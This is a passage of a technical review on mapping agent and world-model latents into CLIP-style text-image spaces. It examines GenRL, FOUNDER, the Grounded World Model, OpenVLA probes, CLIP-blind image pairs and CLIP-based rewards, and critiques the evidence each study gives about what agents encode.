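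Ortho avoids this by holding the other concepts fixed, but this requires larger edits. If two concept vectors have a cosine of ρ, removing a score of size s from one without changing the other requires an edit of length s/√(1 − ρ²). At a cosine of 0.9, the highest that Canizales and colleagues allow on their list, this is 2.3 times s. The edited embedding may then be unlike that of any image, in which case the head's response to it is weak evidence of how the head treats ordinary images. Ortho also holds the other scores fixed only in CLIP's space. They change after the return map is applied, as the score for "wheels" did when "ears" was erased.

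Even a clean effect can be attributed to the wrong concept. In the earlier case where the latent contained only information about the lock, erasing "dungeon" would remove that information. If the agent's behaviour then changed, it would be because the lock information was gone, since the latent never contained a dungeon concept.

A more convincing experiment would also erase concepts absent from the image, or random directions with edits of the same size, and count only effects larger than those of these controls. Supervised probes on the returned latent would show which other concepts the edit changed. Canizales and colleagues found that the most common sets were fairly stable between two halves of the images in a class, but this doesn't test whether the names are right, since the same edit should affect similar images in similar ways whatever it is called.

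The absence of an effect is even harder to interpret. If the aligner discards information about the lock, no erasure in CLIP's space can show that an agent uses it. Mapping the latent to CLIP's space and back would also remove that information, so the agent might behave differently even with nothing erased. A simple improvement would be to map back only the change, r − u, using the return map's matrix without its offset, and add it to the original latent, which would preserve everything the aligner discards.

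### A map trained to keep the classifier's decisions

An alternative is to train the map on the classifier's decisions from the start. Sammani, Fischer and Deligiannis do this in *CLIP-Free, Label Free, Unsupervised Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025). They use an ordinary text encoder in place of CLIP and embed a sentence such as "an image of a goldfish" for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. A small network then maps the classifier's latent z to a vector v in the text encoder's space. Let pᵢ be the probability of class i computed from the similarity between v and the sentence for that class, and oᵢ the probability that the original classifier gave it. Training minimises

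−Σ oᵢ log pᵢ

This is smallest when the two sets of probabilities are equal. The method needs no labels, and both the classifier and the text encoder stay frozen. Moayeri and colleagues similarly suggested training an aligner on the source model's own predictions.

In the main results for 17 classifiers, accuracy changed by less than 0.4 percentage points. ResNet-50, for example, went from 76.1% to 75.8%. The rate of agreement on individual images would be a better measure of whether decisions were preserved, because two equally accurate models can make different mistakes. But the objective directly rewards agreement, including agreement on mistakes, whereas fitting an aligner to CLIP does not. In the experiment by Hu and colleagues, the mapped latents gave the correct class for 84 of the 145 images that ResNet18 got wrong, so they failed to preserve the classifier's decision in at least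 58% of those cases. A map trained on decisions should preserve them much better.

The concept bottleneck built on top of the map is a different matter. Sammani and colleagues score v against about 20,000 common English words, leaving out class names and close relatives. They then weight each word by its similarity to the class sentences. If C has the word vectors as rows and U the class vectors, the bottleneck's class scores are

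U CᵀC v

compared with U v for the map alone. The two agree in general only if CᵀC is a multiple of the identity matrix. Training preserves the decisions made from U v, so the accuracy figures above do not carry over to the bottleneck.

There is a more basic limit on what the concept scores can show. If the text space has fewer than 1,000 dimensions and the class vectors span it, every word vector c is a weighted sum of class vectors, Σ αᵢuᵢ. Its score is then

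c·v = Σ αᵢ(uᵢ·v)

which is a weighted sum of the class scores. A high score for "fins" may therefore only mean that the model predicts a fish, even if the fins are out of view. Two images with the same class scores get the same concept scores, whatever else their latents contain. The small network is also nonlinear, so the argument that a simple map adds little of its own does not apply.

The method preserves the decisions better than an aligner into CLIP does, but its words describe the decision more than the evidence for it. Applied to an agent, it would preserve the choice of action, which is what one wants to explain. But an agent with few actions provides only a few numbers to match at each step. These would determine the mapped vector along only a few directions, and the score for "a locked door" could depend mostly on the arbitrary values that training gave the vector along the others.

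## Agents and world models connected to text-image spaces

An image classifier's latent depends on a single image, but the latent of an agent with memory depends on earlier frames and actions as well as the current frame. Two identical views of an empty corridor can give different latents if the agent passed a locked door on one route and an open door on the other. In DreamerV3, the recurrent state also helps predict the next frame, so the latent may contain information about things the agent has not yet encountered. Anyone fitting an aligner to an agent must therefore choose which images supply the target for each latent.

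### Frames and clips as targets

The simplest target is the CLIP embedding of the current frame. The alternative is to embed the last few frames with a video-language model, which places short videos and written descriptions in one space, as CLIP does with images and text.

Suppose a walking robot's latent has two uncorrelated coordinates, x for pose and v for speed, each with mean zero and variance 1. A single frame shows the pose but not the speed, so its embedding might be x·p, while the embedding of a clip might be x·p + v·q, where p and q are fixed vectors. Fitting a linear map W from latents to embeddings by least squares then gives W = (p, 0) for the frames and W = (p, q) for the clips. With frame targets, a running robot and one balancing in the same pose would get identical scores for "running", although their latents differ.

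Clips also omit earlier events. The video-language model in GenRL and FOUNDER, described below, takes eight frames at a time, so training doesn't teach the aligner to preserve information about a door the agent passed 20 frames ago. A clip embedding also combines information from different moments. If the agent opens a locked door halfway through the clip, the embedding reflects both states, and the scores for "locked door" and "open door" are not reliable guides to the door's present state. Frame targets are therefore better for questions about the present, and clip targets for questions about motion or a recent change.

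To look for predictions, one could pair the latent with later frames instead. But those frames depend partly on the agent's next action, so a good fit might only mean that the latent encodes that action.

### GenRL

*GenRL* (Mazzaglia, Verbelen and colleagues, 2024) is a five-step method for giving agents tasks in words without writing a reward function or collecting captions.

1. Train a world model on recorded frames and actions. An encoder turns each frame into a state, a recurrent network keeps the history separately, and a decoder reconstructs the frame from its state.
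2. Embed eight-frame clips from the same recordings with InternVideo2, a frozen video-language model whose embeddings have 768 numbers.
3. Train a "connector", a recurrent network that takes a clip's embedding and predicts the world-model states of its frames in order.
4. Train another network, f, to compensate for the modality gap. It receives a video embedding e with random noise ε added and learns to restore the original, by minimising ‖e − f(e + ε)‖².
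5. Embed a written prompt, pass it through f as if it were a noisy video embedding, and use the connector to turn the result into a sequence of target states. Then train a policy inside the world model, with a reward for reaching states similar to the targets.

The paper calls the network in step 4 an aligner, but "denoiser" is a less confusing name because, unlike the aligners described so far, the network stays within the text-video space and never takes a latent as input. None of the training before the prompt arrives uses text. The recordings, with all rewards removed, came partly from an exploring agent and partly from agents trained on particular tasks.

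The connector and the denoiser are both nonlinear, and the connector runs from the text-video space to the agent's states, which is the opposite direction to an aligner. The one linear projection is in the reward. If s is a state the agent reaches and s* is the target state, the reward is

cos(g(s), g(s*))

where g is the first linear layer of the world model's decoder. This projection does not lead to the text-video space. Because an agent may start out lying on the ground when the target sequence begins in mid-run, the method also slides the target along the agent's trajectory until the two match best.

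Mazzaglia and colleagues tested GenRL on simulated walking robots and a robot arm in a kitchen. They rescaled the scores so that a random policy gets 0 and an expert gets 1. On 14 tasks that the recordings covered, GenRL averaged 0.80, while the best method without a world model averaged 0.41. GenRL was weaker on some kitchen tasks that end in a still scene, because the target states it inferred tended to move slightly.

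The group had tuned the prompts to get good results. For example, they used "spider running fast" to make the four-legged robot run, and "praying" to make either of the two-legged robots sit on its knees. A high score for "praying" on one of these agents' latents would therefore indicate posture at most. The video-language model also had trouble telling directions apart, so the group counted flips in either direction as correct. An aligner into the same space would probably have the same trouble.

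GenRL's decoder turns the target states for a prompt into pictures, which show how the agent interprets the prompt. In Minecraft, a more complex game, the pictures were blurry but showed the right kind of landscape. This method translates a phrase into the agent's states, but it doesn't describe a given latent in words.

### WM-CLIP and the comparison of frames with clips

WM-CLIP, a baseline in the same paper, is closer to an aligner. It is trained with a squared-error loss to predict the embedding of the last eight frames from a world-model state, including the recurrent part. Its reward is the cosine similarity between the predicted embedding and the text embedding of the prompt. One would fit and query an aligner the same way, but its map would be an affine function instead of a four-layer network.

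WM-CLIP averaged 0.70 on the 14 tasks, a little below GenRL. Mazzaglia and colleagues also trained a version whose targets were single frames embedded by SigLIP. The table gives their average results for each type of task.

| Tasks | Single frames, SigLIP | Eight-frame clips, InternVideo2 |
|---|---|---|
| Standing (3 tasks) | 0.90 | 0.74 |
| Walking and running (7 tasks) | 0.20 | 0.67 |
| Kitchen (4 tasks) | 0.03 | 0.71 |
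| All 14 tasks | 0.30 | 0.70 |

The results for standing, walking and running fit the idea that a single frame lacks information about motion. But the two versions also use different embedding models, and the kitchen results suggest this difference matters too. One frame is enough to show that a burner is red or a cabinet is open, yet the frame version scored close to zero on these tasks. With clips, one of the three methods without a world model improved from 0.23 to 0.41, and the other two got slightly worse. A fairer test would keep the embedding model the same and give it, for instance, eight copies of one frame.

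In another experiment, the effect of the modality gap depended on the direction of the map. Over a wider set of tasks, GenRL's average fell from 0.76 to 0.17 without the denoiser, while adding the denoiser to WM-CLIP raised its average only from 0.67 to 0.68. GenRL's connector is trained on video embeddings, so the text embedding it later receives as input is unlike anything in its training. WM-CLIP only compares its output with the text embedding. This supports the earlier explanation of why mapping latents into the text-image space works better than sending phrases the other way through a map fitted on images.

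An agent trained on one prompt only compares states under that prompt, so concept bias has no effect on what it learns. That bias can still distort the ranking of a concept list, so the WM-CLIP result does not mean that someone producing such a ranking can ignore the gap.

### FOUNDER

Each state that GenRL's connector predicts describes a single frame. *FOUNDER* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) keeps the full DreamerV3 latent, including its history. Its mapping network takes a clip's embedding and outputs a probability distribution over the latent at the clip's last frame. The network is trained to match the distribution that the world model produces. A text prompt first passes through GenRL's denoiser and then becomes a single goal latent.

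The reward also changed. A separate network D learns from the recordings to predict how many steps lie between two latents, as a fraction of the sequence length. For a current latent z and a goal latent z*, the reward is

r = −D(z, z*)

so the agent gains by getting closer to the goal in time, even if its current state doesn't look like the goal.

Like GenRL's connector, the mapping runs from the text-video space to the agent's latents. It is not affine, since part of its output is a set of probabilities. Training also includes a network that reconstructs the clip's embedding from the mapped latent, so that the mapping keeps information about the earlier frames. Like an aligner, this network maps latents to embeddings, but it learns from mapped latents rather than the agent's own and is used only to aid training.

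FOUNDER averaged 0.81 over 19 tasks, compared with 0.60 for GenRL and 0.57 for WM-CLIP. On the 14 tasks that the FOUNDER and GenRL papers share, GenRL averaged 0.67 in the FOUNDER paper and 0.80 in its own, so small differences between the methods deserve little weight. Wang and colleagues take WM-CLIP's lower score as evidence that working in the world model's space is better than working in the video-language model's. This does not follow from their results, because FOUNDER did worse than WM-CLIP when its reward was cosine similarity to the goal latent instead of distance in time.

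They also checked each method's reward against the true reward on seven of the walking-robot tasks. In the table, precision is the share of trajectories the method marked as good that really were good, and recall is the share of good trajectories that it marked as good.

| Method | Average task score (19 tasks) | Correlation with true reward (7 tasks) | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenRL | 0.60 | 0.12 | 0.47 | 0.44 |
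| WM-CLIP | 0.57 | 0.40 | 0.61 | 0.69 |
| FOUNDER with cosine reward | 0.52 | −0.02 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| FOUNDER | 0.81 | 0.54 | 1.00 | 0.47 |

WM-CLIP's row is the most relevant to aligners because its reward is the similarity between a mapped agent latent and a phrase. The correlation of 0.40 means these scores partly follow the agent's actual behaviour. However, Wang and colleagues averaged both rewards over whole trajectories, so the correlation does not measure how accurate the score is at individual steps.

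GenRL and WM-CLIP had similar task scores, but GenRL's reward correlated much less closely with the true reward. This suggests that an agent's success is a poor measure of how accurate its reward is, though the comparison is rough because the correlations leave out the kitchen tasks. Agents could also earn a reward without doing the task if they reached states that resembled the target closely enough. A GenRL agent might wave its arm near a light switch without turning on the light, and a FOUNDER agent with the cosine reward might stand still when told to run.

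### Predicting inside a language-aligned space

An aligner connects a model to language after it has been trained. *Grounded World Model* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) avoids this step with a world model that predicts directly in the latent space of a frozen video-language embedding model, Qwen3-VL-Embedding-8B. The embedding model's encoder E turns a clip into 1,620 vectors of 4,096 numbers each, and its readout B condenses them into one vector that can be compared with text.

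Only the predictor P, a five-layer transformer with 747 million parameters, is trained. It receives the current frame and five rendered pictures of where a candidate movement would take the robot's arm. These pictures show only the arm, on a black background, so P must predict how the objects will respond. P is trained to match E's encoding of the clip that actually followed. The training data are videos with the robot's movements, without captions or rewards.

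The planner then scores each candidate movement a against the instruction ℓ, given the current frame o:

score(a) = cos(B(P(E(o, a))), B(ℓ, E(o)))

It carries out the movement with the highest score.

WISER, the main test of the Grounded World Model, is a simulated table with four cubes and three printed pictures. Each instruction names a cube and a destination, and finding them can require general knowledge, such as facts about animals or landmarks. The model completed 87% of 288 tasks with new pictures and wording. Ten robot policies fine-tuned on the same demonstrations averaged 22%, and the best reached 47%.

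The planner had the advantage of choosing among 12 demonstrated movements, while the policies had to generate their own. The policies still executed their movements well, but went to the wrong cube or destination. The planner also received each instruction in two parts, one for picking up and one for placing. With undivided instructions, its success rate fell to 73%, still well above the best policy's.

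A version trained on real robot data completed 55 of 60 picking and placing steps on a physical arm, compared with 52 for a planner that relies on a remotely hosted vision-language model.

Li and colleagues also replaced the predictions with recordings of what each movement would really lead to, which tests the embedding space alone.

| Embedding model | Success with real future clips (%) |
|---|---|
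| Qwen3-VL-Embedding-8B | 93 |
| WeMM-Embedding-9B | 88 |
| Qwen3-VL-Embedding-2B | 33 |
| Perception Encoder (CLIP-style) | 0 |

In the last row, even an aligner that reproduced the embeddings perfectly would have given scores that never led to a completed task, while choosing among the movements at random would succeed about 8% of the time. This is a reason for caution about mapping a robot's latents into a CLIP-style space. However, the test may exaggerate the weakness of CLIP-style models, because they normally embed text by itself, while the queries to the Qwen model combined the instruction with the current frame.

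In another variant, the predictor learned to output the readout's final vector directly, which is closer to what an aligner does. It did as well as the main version on the training tasks, at 92%, but reached only 61% on the new ones. Li and colleagues chose to predict the full set of vectors because the full set preserves the layout of the scene over time, though they note that the comparison doesn't show what caused the drop. The result suggests that an aligner that fits familiar scenes well may not fit new ones.

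This design cannot be used to study an existing agent, because the world model's states come from the embedding model's encoder and provide no information about what another policy has learned to represent. If the encoder does not distinguish a locked door from an open one, the world model cannot predict the difference. The predictor also starts from the current frame alone, so it has no memory of what is out of view. The planner needs another component to propose movements, and it took about 2.5 seconds to score 16 of them on the physical robot.

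The connection between the words and the behaviour is certain here, because the score determines which movement the robot makes. With an aligner, one has to show by intervention that the agent uses the concept behind a high score. One could also compare a predicted clip with other phrases that serve as warnings, such as "the cup falls over", before letting the robot move. The experiments only use instructions, so they don't show whether such warnings would be reliable.

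### Recovering changes from a robot policy

In *Emergent World Representations in OpenVLA*, Molinari, Nevali and colleagues (2025) fitted linear maps to the activations of OpenVLA, a trained policy. OpenVLA has 7 billion parameters, takes a camera image and an instruction, and outputs movements for a robot arm. It learned by imitating demonstrations and has no separate world model. The researchers tested whether its activations nevertheless contain information about how the scene will change.

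Let eₜ be the average of OpenVLA's image-patch embeddings at step t, and aₜ the activations of one of its layers, averaged in the same way. A probe receives aₜ and predicts the change over the next K steps:

Δe = eₜ₊ₖ − eₜ

Predicting eₜ₊ₖ itself would be a much easier test, because neighbouring frames are so similar that copying the current embedding would give a high R².

The data were 400 episodes from four sets of simulated tasks, about 67,000 steps in all. On held-out steps, the best probes reached an R² of 0.09 to 0.18 for changes over one step (K = 1), depending on the task set, and 0.52 to 0.67 for changes over 30 steps (K = 30). Single-step changes are mostly noise, which probably explains the low values for K = 1. Linear probes had a higher R² than two-layer networks in 42 of 48 comparisons, and the networks were never significantly better. Molinari and colleagues acknowledge that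 400 episodes may have been too few for the networks.

Probes that received only the current embedding eₜ did worse than the best probes on the activations. The group concludes that OpenVLA has developed an implicit world model, but simpler explanations are possible. Averaging the patches discards much of the information about where things are, and OpenVLA's layers may have combined some of that information into the activations before the averaging. The policy also computes its next movement from the activations, and knowing that movement would help predict the change even if the policy had no information about the movement's effects. For K = 30, the best probes in all four task sets used both the embedding and the activations, so some of their advantage may come from having more inputs.

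The probes' targets are probably not in a text-image space. Molinari and colleagues call them CLIP embeddings, but they compare them with OpenVLA's activations by cosine similarity, which requires both to have the same number of dimensions. The activations have 4,096 dimensions, while the shared space of the CLIP models in the earlier experiments has 512 or 1,024. The targets are therefore more likely to be image patches in the form that OpenVLA's language model receives. Even if they came directly from CLIP's image encoder, an average over patches would not be the projected vector that CLIP compares with text.

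The study does not use text queries. The researchers propose using a sparse autoencoder to decompose the predicted changes, so that a person could check them before the robot moves, but they did not train one. The study adds evidence that linear maps can recover some visual information from a policy's activations, about as well as small nonlinear networks can.

### World-model latents as input to a language model

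*From Foresight to Forethought* (Wu, Tian and colleagues, 2025) uses a vision-language model to describe an agent's latents in words. In its system, FOREWARN, a robot policy proposes several plans, such as different ways to pick up a mug. A frozen DreamerV3 world model predicts the sequence of latents that would follow from each plan. A linear layer maps each latent to an input token for the vision-language model Llama 3.2, replacing the image tokens it would normally receive. Llama then describes each outcome in text and picks the plan that best suits the request, such as serving a cup of water to a guest.

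Like an aligner, the linear layer maps latents towards language. But its output lies in the language model's input space, where the training does not make a latent's cosine similarity to a phrase meaningful. The group trained the layer together with Llama on questions about the robot's behaviour and kept the world model fixed.

Llama has many layers and was adapted to these latents, so it can compute things that no linear map could, such as whether the colours of a key and a door match. A correct description therefore shows that the latents contain the necessary information in some form, but not that an aligner could extract it. Llama's text may also reflect what the training descriptions usually mention, as with the captioners discussed earlier.

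Wu and colleagues report that FOREWARN improved the original policy by over 30% and did about 40% better than alternatives in which the vision-language model predicted the outcomes itself. They also found that Llama could recognise details from the latents that it could not recognise in images decoded from them. This suggests that a world model's latents can contain details that its decoded images lose, and an aligner fitted to embeddings of those images would not be trained to preserve them. The original camera frames would be safer targets.

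### Following prompts and reading latents

The table compares the maps in these systems. A plain aligner's row would need "agent's latents" in the second column, a space shared with text in the third, and "yes" in the last.

| Map | From | To | Linear or affine? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenRL, connector | Text-video space | World-model states | No |
| GenRL, denoiser | Text-video space | Text-video space | No |
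| GenRL, reward projection | World-model states | Features inside the decoder | Yes |
| WM-CLIP | Agent's latents | Text-video space | No |
| FOUNDER, mapping | Text-video space | Agent's latents | No |
| Grounded World Model, readout | Predicted clip encoding | Text-video space | No |
| OpenVLA study, linear probes | Agent's latents | Changes in image-patch embeddings | Yes |
| FOREWARN, linear layer | Agent's latents | Language model's input space | Yes |

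No row meets all three conditions. Apparently no published study fits a plain affine map from a trained agent's latents to CLIP and then queries those latents with words. One could easily be in the appendix of a robotics paper, which is where WM-CLIP's four-layer network is described. Unless one turns up, the only direct evidence that latents can be queried with words through an affine map comes from image classifiers.

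GenRL and FOUNDER follow prompts successfully, but that cannot fill this gap, because their maps run from words to latents. For the prompt "a locked door", the map only has to produce one latent that is typical of standing at a locked door. It could do this even if no linear map could recover from an arbitrary latent whether the door was locked. The prompts also only have to produce the right behaviour. For example, the prompt "praying" was enough to make a robot kneel.

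WM-CLIP maps from a world model's latents into CLIP's embedding space, as an aligner would, and its results make it plausible that an affine aligner would work on a world model. The results could overstate how well it would work, because WM-CLIP uses a four-layer network, which can compute things that an affine map cannot. They could also understate it, because training a policy on a score steers it towards states where the score is wrongly high, and only reading the latents does not have this effect.

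The missing experiment would take fairly little work, because Mazzaglia and colleagues have released their code and data. One could replace WM-CLIP's network with an affine map, measure its R² on new episodes, and compare the scores for "the light is on" and "the light is off" with the state of the light in the kitchen simulator.

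## Tests of whether the distinctions an agent acts on survive

A distinction that an agent acts on can disappear at two points on the way to a concept score. The text-image model may give the two situations almost the same embedding, and then even a perfect aligner cannot separate them. Or the two embeddings may differ and the aligner may drop the difference, as it dropped the lock in the earlier worked example. The first problem calls for another text-image model, and the second calls for a different fit of the aligner or more varied frames. Experiments that feed images directly to CLIP, without an aligner, isolate the first problem.

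### Image pairs that CLIP embeds alike

In *Eyes Wide Shut?*, Tong and colleagues (2024) searched ImageNet and a set of web pictures for "CLIP-blind pairs", meaning pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.95 in CLIP's space and below 0.6 in DINOv2's. The two pictures might show a dog facing left and a dog facing right. People correctly answered 95.7% of simple questions about the differences.

The group sorted the differences into nine patterns and built a test with 15 pairs of pictures for each pattern. Each pair has two descriptions, and a model passes only if it matches both to the right pictures. Random guessing would pass 25% of the time. The table shows the percentage of pairs that five of the ten models passed on five of the nine patterns.

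| Model | Parameters (millions) | Orientation | State | Count | Position | Colour | All nine patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 (OpenAI) | 428 | 13 | 20 | 20 | 13 | 53 | 19 |
| MetaCLIP ViT-H/14 | 986 | 7 | 60 | 13 | 7 | 53 | 25 |
| SigLIP ViT-SO/14 | 877 | 27 | 53 | 40 | 20 | 67 | 38 |
| DFN ViT-H/14 | 986 | 20 | 73 | 27 | 27 | 67 | 39 |
| EVA02 ViT-bigE/14+ | 5,045 | 13 | 67 | 27 | 27 | 67 | 33 |

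Each pattern has only 15 pairs, so one pair changes its score by 6.7 points and small differences mean little. The improvement on states and conditions, from 3 pairs to 11, is large enough to take seriously, and it is encouraging for questions such as whether a door is open. Scores on orientation and position stayed near or below the guessing rate even in a model with five billion parameters. Tong and colleagues conclude that more data and larger networks help only with colour and state.

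Scores below the guessing rate need some explanation. Let u₁ and u₂ be the embeddings of the two pictures and t₁ and t₂ those of their descriptions. A model passes if

(u₁ − u₂)·t₁ > 0 and (u₁ − u₂)·t₂ < 0

The descriptions share most of their words, so t₁ and t₂ are similar and the two products tend to have the same sign. When they do, the model picks the same picture for both descriptions and fails. The paired comparison recommended earlier for the modality gap requires only that (u₁ − u₂)·(t₁ − t₂) be positive, which guessing would achieve half the time. Every pair that passes the strict test also passes this one, as do some that fail the strict test. An embedding can therefore contain a usable difference and still score badly in the table.

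*un²CLIP* (2025) notes that the pairs are adversarial to the original CLIP model, so the 19% does not estimate how often CLIP confuses ordinary pictures. The newer models may lead partly because the pairs were not selected against them. Pairs of game frames, however, may commonly have a cosine above 0.95 if they are as alike as the retinal photographs discussed earlier, which have a typical cosine of about 0.97.

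A failure could also come from the text encoder. Tong and colleagues compared CLIP's results with those of LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP, two language models that receive CLIP's image features through a trained connection and do not use its text encoder. Across the nine patterns, their accuracy correlated with CLIP's at more than 0.7. Nine patterns is a small sample, but the result suggests that part of the weakness is in the image embeddings, and rewording a phrase could not fix that part.

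### Repairs to the target space

Attempts to fix the confused pairs have had mixed success. The DINOv2-based method in *Kernel-based Unsupervised Embedding Alignment for Enhanced Visual Representation in Vision-language Models* raised accuracy by 2.2 to 3.0 percentage points for three versions of CLIP. The test has 135 pairs, so this is a gain of three or four pairs, which is too small to support the paper's claim that the method "greatly overcomes" CLIP's shortcomings. *un²CLIP* also fine-tunes the image encoder and reports a better average than the original for every CLIP model it tried.

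Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *VITRIX-CLIPIN*, change the training data instead. They use about four million examples from an image-editing dataset, each with a picture, an edited version that differs in some detail, and a caption for both. The caption of the edited picture serves as an especially difficult wrong answer. If s(x, y) is the cosine between picture x and caption y, and τ the temperature, the loss for picture i is

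−log [ exp(s(xᵢ, yᵢ)/τ) / ( Σₖ exp(s(xᵢ, yₖ)/τ) + Σₘ exp(s(xᵢ, y′ₘ)/τ) ) ]

where the y′ₘ are the captions of the edited versions. A second term does the same with captions as queries and edited pictures as wrong answers. Ordinary contrastive training seldom puts two nearly identical pictures in one batch, so a model can do well at it without encoding small differences. The group reports substantial gains on the blind-pair test with no loss on broader classification and retrieval.

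This recipe would suit a simulator particularly well, because a program can render one game state twice with a single variable changed and write both captions from the recorded state. Training on these pairs would encourage the text-image model to encode exactly the variables that the agent's task depends on.

### CLIP as a reward

In *Vision-Language Models Are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023) tested CLIP on an agent's own frames. They trained a simulated humanoid robot whose only reward was the cosine similarity between CLIP's embeddings of the rendered frame and of a prompt such as "a humanoid robot kneeling". They used no map to align embeddings, so none of the failures can come from one.

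The robot learned five of eight poses. One author watched 100 episodes of each and counted an episode as a success if the robot held the pose for at least half of it. Kneeling, the lotus position, standing up, raised arms and the splits all had a 100% success rate. Hands on hips reached 64%, while crossed arms and standing on one leg scored 0%. Rocamonde and colleagues suspect that CLIP cannot distinguish hands on hips or crossed arms from ordinary standing. They attribute the failure to stand on one leg to the robot's round feet, which may make balancing that way impossible.

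Failed training is only indirect evidence about an embedding, because the robot also has to find the pose by trial and error. For kneeling, the group therefore also compared the reward with human labels of individual frames. If ρ is the correlation between the two, their distance measure is

D = √((1 − ρ)/2)

which is 0 for perfect agreement and about 0.71 for no correlation. The distance shrank steadily as the CLIP models grew, but success did not rise steadily. Three models, up to ViT-H/14, produced no successful kneeling at all, and the largest, ViT-bigG/14, produced 100%. The smaller models' scores thus contained some information about kneeling that training could not turn into behaviour. Someone who only wants to read an agent's latents might still be able to use those scores. Moayeri and colleagues' text queries used ViT-B/16, which is smaller than two of the three models that failed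 here.

The look of the simulation mattered almost as much as the size of the model. With the simulator's default colours and the largest CLIP model, the robot knelt successfully in 36% of episodes. More realistic textures raised this to 91%, and a better camera position to 100%. On a simpler task, driving a small car up a hill, training failed with the original line drawing but succeeded every time with a textured mountain.

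This suggests an easy way to improve aligners. One could render the same game states with realistic textures, embed those pictures with CLIP, and fit the aligner from the agent's original latents to these embeddings instead of to embeddings of the frames the agent saw.

Rocamonde and colleagues also tried a baseline prompt, "a humanoid robot", to remove irrelevant variation. At full strength, the method keeps only the part of the frame's embedding along the line between the baseline and goal prompts, so the reward depends only on the difference between the two concept scores. Most intermediate strengths worked better than either extreme, so using only that difference probably discards something useful along with the irrelevant variation.

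These poses are static. Motion is probably harder, as GenRL's trouble with the direction of a flip suggests.

### Game variables in two world models

Before attributing a lost distinction to the map, one should check that the source model encodes the distinction in a form a linear map can use. Zhang (2026), in *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, ran this check on two world models trained on the Atari games Breakout and Pong. IRIS turns each frame into 16 discrete tokens and predicts the next tokens with a transformer. DIAMOND generates the next frame by diffusion, gradually removing noise from an image.

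For each game, Zhang recorded 10,000 frames and read the true positions from the console's memory. He trained a ridge regression and a small nonlinear network to predict each variable from every layer, using five-fold cross-validation. The table gives R² at the best layer for Breakout.

| Variable | Raw pixels | IRIS, ridge | IRIS, nonlinear | DIAMOND, ridge | DIAMOND, nonlinear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
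| Ball, horizontal | −1.31 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| Ball, vertical | −0.48 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| Paddle | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| Score | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The near-perfect results for the paddle and the score are little evidence about the world models, since the raw pixels do equally well. The results for the ball are more informative. Neither model's ridge probe recovers its position exactly in Breakout, although both exceed an R² of 0.95 in Pong, where the picture is simpler. If the ball's horizontal position is spread evenly across the screen, an R² of 0.85 leaves a typical error of about 11% of the screen's width, large enough that a player would often miss the ball.

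The probes may understate what the latents contain. With shuffled labels, R² was around −0.5, whereas a probe with little overfitting would score about zero. This indicates substantial overfitting, which lowers scores on new frames. Scores could also be too high if neighbouring, almost identical frames ended up in different folds, and the paper does not mention keeping each episode in a single fold.

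In DIAMOND, how well a linear map recovers the ball's position depends heavily on the layer. At the narrowest layer, ridge regression reaches 0.81 for the ball's horizontal position. Two stages into the decoder it falls to −0.27, while the nonlinear probe still reaches 0.91. An aligner fitted to that decoder layer would be unlikely to show where the ball is, even if the text-image model encoded balls perfectly.

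Zhang also pushed the activations of IRIS along each ridge probe's direction and measured how much the predicted next tokens changed. For the ball and the paddle, the size of the push correlated with the size of the change at about 0.97, which he takes as confirmation that the model uses these directions. This is weak evidence, because a larger push in almost any direction should cause a larger change. A control with random directions, or a check that the predicted ball moves the right way, would make the case much stronger. The experiment also measured only the world model's predictions and not a policy's actions, so it doesn't show whether a player trained with IRIS acts on these directions.

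*Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models* (Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider, 2026) is a similar study that covers speed, which neither table so far includes. It used nonlinear probes on DreamerV3 and two other world models in three simple control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart, and reported each error as a percentage of the error with shuffled targets. Errors were mostly 0% to 7% for positions and 3% to 22% for velocities. Models that received pixels encoded velocity much less accurately than models that received the simulator's state.

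Some agents nevertheless earned high rewards while their world models predicted their own future latents badly, even a few steps ahead. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider suggest that the policy may compensate for the world model's errors. Good performance therefore does not guarantee an accurate latent, and an inaccurate concept score may come from an inaccurate latent rather than from information lost in the map.

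### Prediction targets in robot navigation

If a borrowed space lacks what an agent needs, forcing the agent to work in that space should make it perform worse. *See What I Need, Dream What I Want* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a result that seems to show this. Its robot policy, RepresentNav, combines features from three frozen vision models into a representation trained together with the policy. Before choosing a path, the policy predicts a summary of the scene at four moments up to 1.6 seconds ahead. The researchers varied what the policy predicts and tested each version on 4,000 trajectories to a given point.

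| Prediction target | Successful trips (%) | Trips with collisions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No prediction | 93.45 | 18.05 |
| Extra latents without any target | 93.35 | 15.90 |
| Pooled features of a general image encoder | 92.75 | 22.00 |
| The policy's own representation, no regulariser | 92.90 | 16.40 |
| The policy's own representation, with regulariser | 95.00 | 13.45 |

Predicting the general encoder's features raised collisions from 18.05% to 22.00%, while the self-constructed target lowered them to 13.45%. But the self-constructed version also has a regulariser, a loss term that keeps the representations spread out. Without it, collisions were 16.40%, so the fairer comparison is 22.00% against 16.40%. Adding latents with no target gave 15.90%, slightly lower than with the self-constructed target and no regulariser.

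Chance is unlikely to explain the main results. With 4,000 trips, the sampling error of each rate is about 0.6 percentage points. Versions without prediction that differed only in the depth of one component ranged from 16.10% to 18.40%, which roughly indicates how much training runs vary. Only the figures of 22.00% and 13.45% lie clearly outside that range.

This result is limited evidence about maps because the policy receives the same visual input in every row, and only the training target for its predictions changes. The extra collisions therefore can't come from information that a map removed from the input. They may instead come from training the policy to predict details that don't help with steering. The evidence is also limited because the general encoder is the image encoder of a vision-language model, and its pooled features are not the vector that a CLIP-style model compares with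 text.

Two other results from Chen and colleagues bear more directly on lost information. The policy collided in 28.70% of trips when it received the concatenated final-layer features of the same three vision models, compared with 18.05% when it received features from layers throughout the models. Much of the information it needed was therefore in earlier layers, or at least easier to use there. The same problem could arise for an aligner, because its target comes from the last layer of CLIP's image encoder.

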